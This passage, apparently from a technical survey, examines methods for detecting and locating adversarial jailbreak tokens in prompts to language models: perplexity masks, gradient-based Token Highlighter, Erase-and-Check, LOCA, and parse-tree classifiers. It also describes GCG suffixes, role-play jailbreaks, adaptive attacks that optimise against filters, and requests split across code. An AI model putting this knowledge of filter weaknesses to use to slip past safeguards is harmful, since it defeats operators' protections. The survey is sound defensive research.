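| 1. Opening word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Ordinary word | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Rare name | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Ordinary word | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Gibberish | −3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6. Gibberish | −2 | 0 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| 7. Ordinary word amid gibberish | 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
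| 8. Gibberish | −4 | −1 | −6 | 1 | 1 |

The two cost columns come from dynamic programming, which keeps only the path with the lowest total to each state. For example, the lowest total with token 6 marked is −3. Marking token 7 as well adds 1, which gives −2, while leaving it unmarked adds a boundary, which gives −1. At token 8 the lowest total is −6, with the token marked. Tracing the choices back from there gives a mask over tokens 5 to 8.

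The λ term makes the method ignore the lone rare name and include the ordinary word amid the gibberish. The mask made by judging each token alone has five boundaries, so with λ = 2 its objective value would be −10 + 10 = 0, no better than marking nothing. Computation time is proportional to the length of the prompt.

A probabilistic version gives each possible mask a probability proportional to exp(−cost). In the example, the mask over tokens 5 to 8 is e⁶, or about 400, times as probable as the empty mask. A token's probability of belonging to an attack is the sum of the probabilities of all masks that include it. Software can display these token probabilities as a heatmap over the text to help a human reviewer.

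By default, λ is 20 and μ is −1. For a 20-token suffix, the discounts add up to 20, which offsets the penalty for exactly one boundary. The method is therefore certain to mark something if the suffix is less probable than a random draw of printable tokens. If there are 50,000 such tokens, this guarantee requires the suffix's perplexity to be above 50,000, far higher than a readable suffix would have.

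Hu and colleagues tested the method on 107 requests with GCG suffixes and 107 without, using the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model that runs on an ordinary processor. The method separated the two groups perfectly. Its masks were less exact with the default settings, but tuning λ and μ for each model improved them.

| Language model and settings | Token precision | Token recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
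| GPT-2, 124 million parameters, default | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters, tuned | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters, tuned | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The tuned figures may be optimistic, because Hu and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest IoU and mention no separate data for choosing them. The comparison prompts are a harder problem, because they were short English sentences with none of the strange but harmless text that real users paste into a chat. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a 2025 report on attacks hidden in retrieved text, considers a similar filter that averages token scores within a sliding window. It warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and may cause many false alarms. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy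 Changes* (2026) adds technical documentation, specialist jargon and multilingual text to these examples, and includes a stress test in which the harmless prompts have higher perplexity than the attacks.

The method also does not assess whether a prompt is harmful. One of the comparison prompts asked for a plan to steal from a charity, and the probabilistic version gave a probability of 0.99997 that it contained no adversarial tokens. That result is correct because the prompt contained none, but an operator would still need another way to identify and refuse the request.

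### Influential tokens

A sentence about how the answer should begin may be perfectly ordinary English and still do most of the work in a jailbreak. To find such tokens, a detector can measure how strongly each one affects the model's readiness to comply. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Token Highlighter*, start from the observation that jailbroken answers often open with an affirmation. They fix one, "Sure, I'd like to help you with this.", call it y, and compute the affirmation loss

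L(x) = −log P(y | x₁, …, xₙ)

Here xᵢ is the embedding of token i, the list of numbers that represents the token at the model's input. A low loss means that the model is likely to produce the affirmation. The influence of a token is the size of the gradient with respect to its embedding:

Influence(xᵢ) = ‖ ∇ₓᵢ log P(y | x₁, …, xₙ) ‖₂

The gradient records how much the log-probability would change if each number in the embedding changed slightly, and the bars combine these changes into one length. Token Highlighter ranks the tokens by influence and selects the top quarter. It then multiplies their embeddings by β, a number between 0 and 1, and leaves the rest alone:

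x′ᵢ = β · xᵢ

The protected model answers this softened version of the prompt. Setting β to zero would wipe out the selected embeddings, which Hu, Chen and Ho equate with deleting the tokens. They set β to 0.3 for Vicuna-7B-v1.5 and 0.5 for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The method needs only one extra forward and backward pass through the model, but it requires access to the model's internals.

Because the length of a gradient has no sign, a token that strongly discourages compliance can have the same measured influence as one that strongly encourages it. For example, gradients of (3, 4) and (−3, −4) both have length 5. The selected tokens are therefore better described as "influential" than as "pushing towards compliance", since some may have been helping the model to refuse.

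Token Highlighter always marks a quarter of the tokens in a prompt, whether the prompt is an attack or a recipe request. If a 40-token prompt contains a 20-token adversarial suffix, it marks 10 tokens and so can cover at most half of the suffix. Hu, Chen and Ho found that in harmless prompts and undisguised harmful requests, the marked tokens were mostly question words, "Please" and punctuation. An operator therefore cannot tell from the marked tokens whether an attack has taken place, though they may help to explain a refusal.

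Hu, Chen and Ho tested the defence on 100 harmful requests using six attacks: GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP, Manyshot and AIM. Like PAIR, TAP has an attacker model rewrite the prompt. Manyshot puts invented conversations before the request, and AIM is a hand-written template. On Vicuna, the defence cut the average attack success rate from 73.0% to 14.2%. Gradient Cuff, a detector, cut it to 24.3%, the best result among rival defences that kept ordinary answers intact. On Llama 2, all the defences brought the rate close to zero, so it is hard to compare their strength on that model.

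In a control experiment, softening randomly chosen tokens protected the models less well than softening those chosen by the gradient, which is evidence that the gradient finds tokens that matter to the attack. But random softening also did hardly any damage to ordinary answers, and Hu, Chen and Ho conclude that the amount of softening may affect usefulness more than the choice of tokens does.

They also combined Token Highlighter with Self Reminder, which adds a reminder about responsible behaviour to the system prompt. The win rate below is the model's score on AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares the model's answers to ordinary questions with those of an older OpenAI model.

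| Defence on Vicuna | β | Attack success rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self Reminder alone | – | 42.7% | 68.4% |
| With Token Highlighter | 0.5 | 36.2% | 65.3% |
| | 0.4 | 24.8% | 59.9% |
| | 0.3 | 2.3% | 53.6% |
| | 0.2 | 1.5% | 32.8% |

Reducing β from 0.4 to 0.3 stops most of the remaining attacks and lowers the win rate by about 6 points. Reducing it further to 0.2 lowers the win rate by 21 points and stops almost no additional attacks. An operator would have to find a suitable β separately for each model.

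Versions of GCG and TAP adapted to the defence did only slightly better against it. The adapted GCG raised the attack success rate by about 10 percentage points on Vicuna and 2 on Llama 2, and the adapted TAP raised it by about 4 on Vicuna and 1 on Llama 2. The same team designed the defence and these attacks, so stronger attacks may be possible.

The published evidence for the masks is a handful of examples. In the GCG examples, every highlighted token was inside the suffix. In a TAP prompt, the highlights included the role-play, the fictional framing and the instruction to begin with an affirmation. That is encouraging for fluent jailbreaks, where improbability does not help locate the adversarial tokens. But Hu, Chen and Ho did not compare the masks with labelled tokens, so they reported no precision or IoU to compare with the results for perplexity.

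### Concealing tokens

If extra tokens hide a harmful request from a filter, the filter can try removing tokens until it recognises the request. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, turned this into a procedure with a guarantee, which they call Erase-and-Check. It works with any filter that returns "harmful" or "safe". For suffixes of up to d tokens, it proceeds as follows:

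1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter on what remains, then erase the last two tokens and run it again, and continue up to the last d tokens.
3. Block the prompt if any of these checks returns "harmful".

Let F be the filter, with 1 for harmful and 0 for safe, and let EC be the result of the whole procedure. Suppose an attacker appends a suffix s to a harmful request P. The theorem is that, for every s of at most d tokens,

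average of EC(P + s) ≥ average of F(P)

where both averages run over the same set of harmful requests. The proof takes one line. If s has k tokens, then erasing k tokens from the end restores P exactly, so P is one of the texts that the filter checks. If the filter flags P, the procedure blocks P + s. The attacker can choose any suffix up to the limit, readable or not, and can know everything about the filter, because none of this changes what the filter returns for the bare request.

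Kumar and colleagues could therefore test the guarantee without running any attacks, by measuring how often the filter recognised harmful requests with no suffix added. Llama 2, instructed to act as the filter, flagged 92% of 520 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. DistilBERT, a small classifier they trained for the purpose, flagged all 120 requests in its test set. These rates hold for every suffix of up to d tokens, but only for requests like those in AdvBench, which are short and openly harmful.

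The theorem also assumes that the attacker leaves the request intact and only adds tokens. If the attacker rewrites the request as a story, erasing tokens will not restore the original, so the guarantee does not cover that prompt.

As with SAID, the repeated checks cause extra false alarms. With d = 20, the filter examines 21 texts. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, the procedure wrongly blocks

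1 − 0.99²¹ = 0.19

or 19% of harmless prompts. Shortened text can also look worse than the full version. The harmless question "How to kill a Python process?" becomes "How to kill a" when the filter erases the end.

The measured false alarm rates were much lower than the independence assumption predicts. Kumar and colleagues report that, at d = 20, Erase-and-Check passed 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. The assumption is too pessimistic because a prompt and the same prompt minus its last word are nearly identical, so a filter that passes one will usually pass the other. DistilBERT also benefited from training data that included shortened harmless prompts labelled as safe.

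The harmless prompts came from ChatGPT and may have been easier to classify than real users' prompts. Hu, Chen and Ho also tested Erase-and-Check, using the protected model as the filter, and describe its false positive rate as large and uncontrollable. A yes-or-no filter has no threshold for the operator to raise, unlike a detector that returns a score. The two results are compatible if the false positive rate depends heavily on the filter and the prompts, which seems likely.

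If the attacker can put the extra tokens anywhere in the prompt, the number of checks grows quickly. A 40-token prompt has 610 contiguous spans of up to 20 tokens, and about 4.6 million different sets of up to six tokens. With DistilBERT, checking the spans took about 0.3 seconds per prompt, and checking the scattered sets took 28 seconds. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scattered its tokens, so an operator might reasonably skip the second set of checks.

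They also tried three shortcuts, none of which has the guarantee. The attacks were GCG suffixes adapted to fool DistilBERT. Without erasures, 12 adversarial tokens reduced the classifier's detection rate to zero.

| Shortcut | How it chooses what to erase | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| RandEC | Checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts | Over 90% |
| GreedyEC | Repeatedly erases the token whose removal most raises the harm score, nine times | Over 94% |
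| GradEC | Uses gradients to adjust a mask over all the tokens, up to 100 times | 76% |

With a 20-token suffix, RandEC has only a 30% chance of checking the exact original request, yet it detected more than 90% of the attacks. DistilBERT must often have flagged the request with a few suffix tokens still attached, or with its last few words missing. So a mask does not have to be exact to be useful. However, the attacks targeted the classifier's output on the full prompt, and an attacker who also optimised against the shortened versions might do better.

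Erase-and-Check classifies a prompt as harmful or safe, but it can also provide a rough mask, because the tokens erased from the first version that the filter flags are candidates for the adversarial tokens. GreedyEC and GradEC search for such tokens directly. Their masks depend on the filter, since a different one might flag the prompt after more or fewer tokens are removed.

### Which tokens matter inside the model

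Gradients show what a small change to a token would do. A more direct test is to change part of the model's processing and see whether the model then refuses. Kumar and Ahuja (2026) do this in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* with a method called LOCA, which compares a successful jailbreak with the bare request that the model refused.

LOCA relies on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often interpret a feature from the texts that activate it. Each feature corresponds to a direction v in the hidden state. LOCA works in one layer at a time:

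1. Run the bare request and the jailbreak through the model and record the hidden state of every token.
2. Pair each token of the jailbreak with one from the bare request. If the jailbreak is longer, tokens of the bare request repeat to fill the gap. The tokens that the chat software adds after the user's message are the same in both and pair exactly.
3. For every token and every direction, estimate how far replacing the jailbreak's component along v with the bare request's would move the model's prediction of its first word towards the refusal.
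4. Make the replacement with the largest estimated effect, recalculate the estimates and repeat.

If h is the jailbreak's hidden state at one token, h₀ is the paired state from the bare request and v has length 1, each replacement computes

h′ = h − v(vᵀh) + v(vᵀh₀)

and leaves everything in h that is unrelated to v as it was.

LOCA restored refusal with about six to eight changes in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and with about nine on average from layer 36 onwards in Gemma-3-27B. Two earlier methods that Kumar and Ahuja adapted for comparison usually failed even after 20 changes. Those methods averaged their estimates over all tokens, and LOCA lost much of its advantage when Kumar and Ahuja made it do the same, so the choice of which token to change matters a great deal.

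The important tokens vary with the layer. In Llama's early layers, LOCA mostly chose tokens from the user's message, with no strong preference for words or punctuation. In the middle layers, it increasingly chose chat template tokens and the punctuation in the user's message. In one successful jailbreak, an AutoDAN prompt about a supposed developer mode, two changes in layer 11 were enough, one at the template token that introduces the assistant's answer and the other at a closing bracket with a full stop.

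The attacker did not write the template token, and it isn't improbable. Its hidden state matters because each layer passes information from earlier tokens to later ones, so by the middle of the model a full stop can carry information about everything before it. Deleting that full stop would probably achieve little. LOCA changes what the model has computed at a token without changing the text, so its results don't directly show which tokens to mask in the prompt.

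How the tokens were paired mattered very little. Kumar and Ahuja also tried pairing the tokens of the user's message at random and by the similarity of their hidden states, and random pairing worked as well as the other methods. They suggest that most tokens in the bare request carry similar safety information, so any of them can supply the replacement. This does not undermine LOCA's choice of which jailbreak token to change, because LOCA still uses the gradient to make that choice. But it does rule out the interpretation that each change undoes the attacker's rewording of one particular word.

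LOCA counts an answer as a refusal if its first word matches that of the original refusal, so a harmful answer can be counted as a refusal. Kumar and Ahuja found that in 10% of the successful jailbreaks on Llama, the harmful answer already began with the same word as the refusal, often "I". LOCA still outperformed the earlier methods in a check of complete answers for 50 Llama prompts.

Das, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features*, extracted harmful concepts from unsafe answers, found the prompt tokens whose hidden states were most similar to those concepts, and identified the sparse-autoencoder features active on those tokens. They then amplified groups of these features in Gemma-2-2B and scored how harmful its answers became. Selecting features from the single most similar token worked about as well as selecting them from all the similar tokens.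 The effect was strongest in the middle and later layers, and much weaker when the features from a harmful prompt were applied to a harmless rewrite of it.

These tokens express the harmful subject, so in the example at the start of this section they would be inside [forbidden request] itself. A filter that deleted them would remove the evidence of harm and leave the manipulation in place. The study covers 265 prompts and one small model, but it shows that a token can be central to a harmful answer without being part of the disguise.

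Neither method could serve as an input filter as it stands. LOCA needs the bare request, which a filter has to identify, and the method of Das and colleagues starts from an unsafe answer, which the model has not yet given when the prompt is screened.

### Blocking or repairing

An operator with a mask can refuse the whole prompt or try to repair it. The better choice depends partly on what happens when the mask is wrong. For example, a user might paste a long error message and ask what it means, and a perplexity filter might mark the message as gibberish.

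| Action | Result for an attack | Result for the error message |
|---|---|---|
| Block the prompt | The model receives nothing | The user gets no answer |
| Delete the span | The bare request remains | The model receives a question about a message it cannot read |
| Mask it with a placeholder | The bare request remains, with a visible gap | The model can ask what was there |
| Soften the tokens | The request remains, with the attack weakened | The model may still understand some of the message |
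| Show it to a reviewer | A person decides | The user waits, then probably gets an answer |

Blocking is safest when the mask is reliable and harmless prompts rarely contain strange text. It would annoy users of a programming site, where harmless prompts often contain such text. Softening is the automatic repair that does the least harm when the mask is wrong, but it requires control of the model's embeddings. A reviewer can use a heatmap well, but not fast enough to keep up with a chat. It is more practical to review a sample of blocked prompts afterwards to find the filter's errors.

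Removing the adversarial suffix leaves the forbidden request in plain wording, and the model still has to refuse it. If the model refuses 95% of such requests, 5% of attacks would succeed even with a perfect mask. Removing the suffix wouldn't help a model with no safety training, because it would answer the request anyway.

The operator can run an intent detector on the repaired prompt instead of relying on the model. This resembles Erase-and-Check, except that a mask specifies in advance which tokens to remove. The detector examines two texts, the original and the repaired version, instead of 21. With the same 1% error rate and independent errors, the false alarm rate would be about 2% instead of 19%. However, the operator loses Erase-and-Check's guarantee, which holds only because that method tries every suffix length up to the limit.

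Errors in the mask then have effects that IoU does not fully capture. With Hu and colleagues' default settings, token precision was 0.89, so about one marked token in nine belonged to the request. Because the method favours contiguous spans, these were probably the words just before the suffix. If the last word of a request names the weapon or the victim, deleting it could lead the detector to classify a harmful request as harmless. Leaving a few suffix tokens in place is probably less serious, since RandEC performed well without exact erasures.

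An adaptive attacker who knows which strings the filter deletes could also insert them into a forbidden request to break it up, and the filter would then restore the request by deleting them. Screening only the original prompt would miss this, so the detector should examine the exact text that the model will receive. If an operator checks the repaired prompt but sends the original, the suffix still reaches the model.

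## Fluency and grammar as evidence of manipulation

An operator who only wants to know whether a prompt contains gibberish needs just one score for the whole prompt, not a mask. The score can measure how improbable the wording is or how ungrammatical it is. Neither measure depends on what the user wants, so a forbidden request in plain, grammatical English passes both.

### One perplexity for the whole prompt

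The simplest filter of this kind flags every prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, tested it in the year that GCG appeared. They used GPT-2 to compute the perplexity of 1,407 GCG prompts, 79 jailbreaks written by people, and about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven datasets. They then looked for the threshold with the highest F2, a relative of F1 that gives more weight to recall:

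F2 = 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP)

The best threshold was 997. Alon and Kamfonas also trained LightGBM, a classifier that combines many small decision trees, on each prompt's perplexity and length in tokens. They don't report the number of false alarms for the simple thresholds, but their F2 scores with and without the hand-written jailbreaks allow a rough estimate.

| Rule | F2, GCG prompts only | GCG prompts caught, of 359 | Harmless prompts flagged, of about 26,000 |
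|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 87.0% | Nearly all | About 270 |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 91.6% | About 335 | About 50 |
| Perplexity and length | 99.1% | 355 | Almost none |

The classifier missed all 23 hand-written jailbreaks in the test set, whose perplexities were like those of ordinary text.

By this estimate, the threshold of 1,000 flagged only about 0.2% of harmless prompts. But two-thirds of the harmless prompts came from a single collection of training instructions, and Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, found much higher false alarm rates on the ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench. This caught at least 99% of GCG prompts but also flagged 6.3% of the AlpacaEval instructions on average. A second version,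 which flagged a prompt if any stretch of 10 tokens was too improbable, had an average false alarm rate of 8.9%. Jain and colleagues call the filter "heavy-handed" when used alone and suggest passing flagged prompts to another defence instead of refusing them.

The false alarm rate of the plain version ranged from 2.7% with perplexities computed by Falcon to 11.1% with those computed by Vicuna. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) notes that perplexities from different language models are not comparable. The threshold of 1,000 therefore applies only to GPT-2, and an operator who uses another model has to find a new one.

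Jain and colleagues also changed GCG's search to favour low perplexity. The resulting suffixes nearly always passed the plain filter, but they worked barely better than no suffix. AutoDAN later overcame this limit of the 2023 search methods.

### What a typing error does

Length helps the classifier because perplexity is an average, so a threshold on it is really a threshold on the proportion of strange tokens. Suppose that ordinary tokens have a typical probability of 1/40 and gibberish tokens 1/50,000, about the same as a random draw from GPT-2's vocabulary. If g is the share of gibberish, the perplexity reaches 1,000 when

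40^(1−g) · 50,000^g = 1,000

which gives g = 0.45. In a 50-token prompt, that is 23 tokens, or about the length of a GCG suffix. In a five-token prompt, it is two or three, and one misspelt word can supply them because the software breaks unfamiliar words into pieces.

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2's perplexity is 137 for "This film is good" and 237 for "This film is bad", which has the opposite meaning. For "This film is goodd", it is 1,045, so one extra letter takes a harmless sentence over the threshold.

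A classifier that takes prompt length as an input can learn to accept high perplexity in short prompts. In *LLM Abuse Prevention Tool Using GCG Jailbreak Attack Detection*, Chen, Yamaguchi and Yamamoto (2025) of Yamaguchi University identify long prompts with errors as the remaining problem. When they added two errors to a long harmless sentence, its perplexity rose from 41 to 1,255.

That is a surprisingly large jump. By the arithmetic above, almost half the tokens in the sentence would have to look random, which is more than two typing errors would normally cause. The result is possible, because a model can give a token a probability far below 1/50,000, but the paper doesn't print the sentence, and a single case can't show how often this happens to real users. This case is still the paper's main reason for adding grammar to the filter.

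### Two kinds of parse tree

A parser is a program that works out the grammar of a sentence and returns it as a tree. A constituency tree groups the words into phrases, and those phrases into larger ones. For "The nurse checked the dose", with S for sentence, NP for noun phrase and VP for verb phrase, it looks like this:

```
S
├── NP
│   ├── Determiner ── The
│   └── Noun ── nurse
└── VP
    ├── Verb ── checked
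    └── NP
        ├── Determiner ── the
        └── Noun ── dose
```

A dependency tree has no phrases. It attaches each word directly to the word that it depends on, with the main verb at the top:

```
checked
├── nurse (subject)
│   └── The (determiner)
└── dose (object)
    └── the (determiner)
```

Every item in a tree is a node. The nodes directly below a node are its children, and a node with no children is a leaf. The dependency tree above has five nodes, and "The" and "the" are leaves.

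English parsers generally return a tree even when the input has no grammar. Suppose that three gibberish tokens follow the sentence about the nurse, and the parser attaches all three to "checked". The tree now has eight nodes, five of them leaves, so the share of leaves has risen from 40% to 63%. A filter can use such changes in shape as evidence of a suffix.

### Parse trees against SQL injection and phishing

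Security researchers were using parse trees long before jailbreaks. Many websites look up users with a query in SQL, a database language, and build the query by pasting in whatever the user typed. In the example that Buehrer, Weide and Sivilotti, in *Using Parse Tree Validation to Prevent SQL Injection Attacks*, used in 2005, a user called greg with the password "secret" produces this:

```
SELECT * FROM scenarios
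WHERE username='greg' AND password='secret';
```

In SQL injection, the user types something that closes the quotation early and continues with SQL of their own, such as an extra condition that is always true. The database then runs a different query from the one the programmer wrote. To prevent this, Buehrer and colleagues parse the query into a tree twice, once with empty slots for the name and password and once with the user's text inserted. An ordinary name only fills a slot, but an injected condition adds a branch, so the software rejects any query whose tree has changed shape. The check takes about three milliseconds.

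Comparing parse trees works for SQL because the language has a formal grammar, so the filter and the database can agree exactly on how to parse a statement. The programmer also wrote the intended query, which gives the filter a correct tree to compare with. An English parser can only estimate the structure of a chat prompt, and a user may legitimately type any sentence, so there is no intended tree that a jailbreak could depart from. Chen, Yamaguchi and Yamamoto cite a parse-tree model for SQL with false positive and false negative rates of 0.01%, but a filter for English should not be expected to match them.

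Programmers also have a better remedy for SQL injection than detection. They can send the query and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models have no equivalent because nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between instructions and data. He is writing about instructions hidden in documents, but a chat model has the same difficulty keeping the operator's rules apart from a user's attempt to replace them.

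Phishing emails are a closer comparison, because they are in ordinary English. Park and Taylor (2015), in *Using Syntactic Features for Phishing Detection*, took eight verbs that are common in phishing, such as "confirm", "update" and "click", and recorded the paths through the constituency tree from each verb to the other words in its sentence. They counted how often each path occurred in phishing and in legitimate emails, and compared the two lists of counts, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

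cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The similarity is 1 if the paths occur in the same proportions and 0 if the lists have no path in common. With the larger of Park and Taylor's two phishing collections, it ranged from 0.22 for "access" to 0.70 for "use". They concluded that syntax was too inconsistent across verbs to identify phishing by itself.

Their examples show why. "Please update your information within 72 hours" comes from a phishing email and "Can I update all my Netscape Bookmarks at the same time?" comes from a legitimate one, yet the path from "update" to "your" is the same as the path from "update" to "my". The words differ more than the grammar does. Phishing emails mostly ask people to confirm their identity or account information, whereas colleagues confirm meetings. Fluent jailbreaks are hard to detect with a parser for the same reason, but optimised suffixes are much more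 likely to be detected because they have hardly any grammatical structure.

### The Yamaguchi classifier

Chen, Yamaguchi and Yamamoto call their detector the syntax trees and perplexity classifier, or STPC. It works as follows:

1. Stanford CoreNLP, a standard parser, builds a dependency tree of the prompt.
2. The software divides the number of leaves by the number of nodes to get the leaf-node ratio.
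3. It computes the average branching factor, which is the average number of children per node that has any.
4. GPT-2 supplies the perplexity of the whole prompt.
5. A small neural network takes these three numbers, passes them through layers of 32 and 16 units, and returns "normal" or "GCG attack".

A normal sentence here means one without a suffix, so it can still be harmful. The paper's example asks for a guide to insider trading. A second classifier therefore checks for harmful content in every prompt that STPC passes. For this classifier, Chen, Yamaguchi and Yamamoto fine-tuned DistilBERT, the small language model that Kumar and colleagues also used, on 4,000 examples.

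The test of STPC used 1,000 normal sentences and 1,000 sentences with GCG suffixes. The baseline was LightGBM trained on prompt length and on perplexity measured in a sliding window.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Normal sentences flagged | Suffixes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity and length | 94.6% | 101 of 1,000 | 7 of 1,000 |
| STPC | 97.25% | 44 of 1,000 | 11 of 1,000 |

STPC improved only on false alarms, which fell from 10.1% to 4.4%, and it missed slightly more attacks. Raising the older classifier's threshold would also have reduced its false alarms and made it miss some more attacks, but the paper doesn't report how close this would have brought its false alarm rate to STPC's.

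In a separate test, the harm classifier missed 26 of 500 harmful sentences (5.2%) and flagged 58 of 500 harmless ones. The harmful sentences came from two collections of hate speech, one of which, ToxiGen, had also supplied training examples. Hate speech differs greatly from a calm request for dangerous instructions, so the miss rate probably doesn't apply to jailbreaks.

Chen, Yamaguchi and Yamamoto then ran both classifiers together on 2,000 sentences and report a "defense success rate" of 90.8%.

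| Actual type | Result: normal | Result: harmful | Result: GCG attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 856 | 44 | 100 |
| Harmful, no suffix | 23 | 460 | 17 |
| GCG attack | 0 | 0 | 500 |

The 90.8% is the share of sentences that received exactly the right label, (856 + 460 + 500)/2,000. An operator would care more that the tool blocked 977 of the 1,000 bad prompts but also 144 of the 1,000 harmless ones. That false alarm rate of 14.4% would be too high for most chat services. The tool took about two-thirds of a second per sentence, of which the harm classifier needed less than a hundredth, so the other stage must take nearly all the time.

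### Does grammar add anything to perplexity?

The two tree features are almost the same measurement. Take a tree with N nodes and L leaves. Every node except the top one is the child of exactly one other node, so there are N − 1 children in total, and N − L nodes that have children. If r is the leaf-node ratio L/N, the branching factor b is

b = (N − 1)/(N − L) = (1 − 1/N)/(1 − r)

In a large tree, 1/N is close to zero, so b is approximately 1/(1 − r). The dependency tree with gibberish attached has r = 5/8 and b = 7/3, which matches the full formula: (7/8)/(3/8) = 7/3.

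The published averages follow this pattern closely, although the paper leaves the top of the tree out of one of its counts. The middle row gives the averages for normal sentences in which Chen, Yamaguchi and Yamamoto randomly deleted, doubled or replaced characters.

| Sentences | Leaf-node ratio r | Branching factor b | 1/(1 − r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.47 | 1.78 | 1.89 |
| Normal, with spelling errors | 0.48 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
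| With GCG suffix | 0.52 | 2.03 | 2.08 |

The branching factor adds only the 1/N term to the leaf-node ratio, and this term depends only on the size of the tree. Rearranging the formula gives N = 1/(1 − b(1 − r)), so a network that receives both features can in principle recover the length of the sentence. The averages in the table imply, very roughly, 18 nodes for normal sentences and 39 for those with suffixes, and an increase is what one would expect from adding a suffix. STPC may therefore be using length, which the older classifier uses explicitly. In that case, the leaf-node ratio would be the only new information from the parser.

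The paper also prints the formula for the branching factor upside down, with the number of parent nodes above the number of children. This gives (N − L)/(N − 1), or very nearly 1 − r, which repeats the leaf-node ratio even more directly. The reported averages, 58.7% for normal sentences and 47.8% for those with suffixes, fit the inverted formula, but the claim in the next sentence that suffixes raise the branching factor fits only the verbal definition. The mistake wouldn't harm the network if the code used either version consistently, but it makes the result harder to reproduce.

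The test counts are also inconsistent. The text gives 100 normal sentences for the combined test in one place and 500 in another, but the results add up to 1,000, which is the only figure that fits the stated total of 2,000.

The false alarm rate is a more serious problem. It was 4.4% in STPC's own test, but in the combined test STPC flagged 10% of 1,000 normal sentences, almost the same rate as the classifier it was supposed to improve on. The combined test drew some of its normal sentences from ToxiGen, which may explain part of the increase. The paper describes ten repeated runs of both classifiers but prints only one set of averages, without naming the classifier. That classifier had an average accuracy of 0.94, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and recognised 89% of normal sentences. If these are STPC's results, it did no better on average than perplexity and length, and the 97.25%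 came from an unusually good run.

Even the favourable test doesn't isolate the effect of grammar. Unlike the baseline, STPC uses a neural network, measures perplexity over the whole prompt instead of a window, and includes tree features. Jain and colleagues found more false alarms with windows than without, so measuring over the whole prompt might account for some of the improvement. Chen, Yamaguchi and Yamamoto never ran their network on perplexity and length without the tree features. They acknowledge that these features differ only slightly between the two kinds of sentence and that perplexity carries the most weight.

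The idea is still reasonable. In the table, spelling errors moved the leaf-node ratio only a fifth of the way from its value for normal sentences to its value for suffixes, while a single error can push a prompt's perplexity over the threshold. If that pattern holds for individual sentences as well as for averages, a parser could clear some of the harmless prompts that a perplexity filter flags. A convincing test would be to train the same network with and without the tree features and compare false alarms on misspelt prompts at the same recall.

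### Whom these filters would wrongly flag

Alon and Kamfonas found that some harmless prompts had ten times the perplexity of the attacks. Most of these prompts were single words or short phrases, especially ones containing code, mathematics, unusual symbols, misspelt English or another language. They plotted the scores for each dataset, including 10,000 prompts about Python code, but gave no false alarm rate for any of these groups.

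In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), perplexity almost perfectly distinguished real chat messages in the WildChat collection from 128 strings that a GCG-based method had produced for proving who owns a model. Jailbreaks may be harder to separate from ordinary messages, because the readable request in front of the suffix lowers the average perplexity. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a filter with a 20-token window caught 81% of unreadable attacks hidden in emails without flagging any harmless emails, and 90.5% when allowed to flag 0.5% of harmless emails. The researchers chose the threshold to give those rates on emails, so the rates may not hold for other kinds of text.

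It is uncertain whether a perplexity filter would wrongly flag people writing in a second language more or less often than native speakers, because misspellings and unusual grammar raise perplexity while a limited vocabulary lowers it. A forum discussion titled *GPT detectors are biased against non native English writers* quotes research which found that second-language writers use less varied words and simpler grammar. Software for detecting machine-written text flags low perplexity, so it tends to flag these writers wrongly. A jailbreak filter flags high perplexity instead, so it might flag a careful second-language writer less often than a careless native speaker. This remains a guess, because the studies of perplexity filters described here don't report results for second-language writers separately.

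Grammar-based filters also have blind spots. A parser can connect little in a column of part numbers or a pasted table, so either may well produce the same flat tree as gibberish. Chen, Yamaguchi and Yamamoto took the normal sentences for their main test from GLUE, a collection of English-language tests, so the 4.4% doesn't cover lists or code. GLUE also includes MultiNLI, the collection on which they trained STPC, so even the English sentences may have been unusually similar to its training data. Other languages would need a different parser and perplexity model. STPC also splits text at spaces, which Japanese doesn't put between words.

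## Separating a request from its wrapping

A parse tree covers one sentence at a time, but a prompt whose sentences are all grammatical can still hide a forbidden request in how they fit together. Structural analysis examines that arrangement. The user can nest the request inside a story, split it into pieces that a later instruction joins, or define a term in one place and ask about it in another.

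CodeAttack, a collection of jailbreaks written as programming tasks, contains examples of splitting. In one, the user asks the model to finish a short Python program that has a queue of words, a function that puts them back together, and a list for the model to fill. Every line is valid code, and no single line contains the request.

### Request and wrapping

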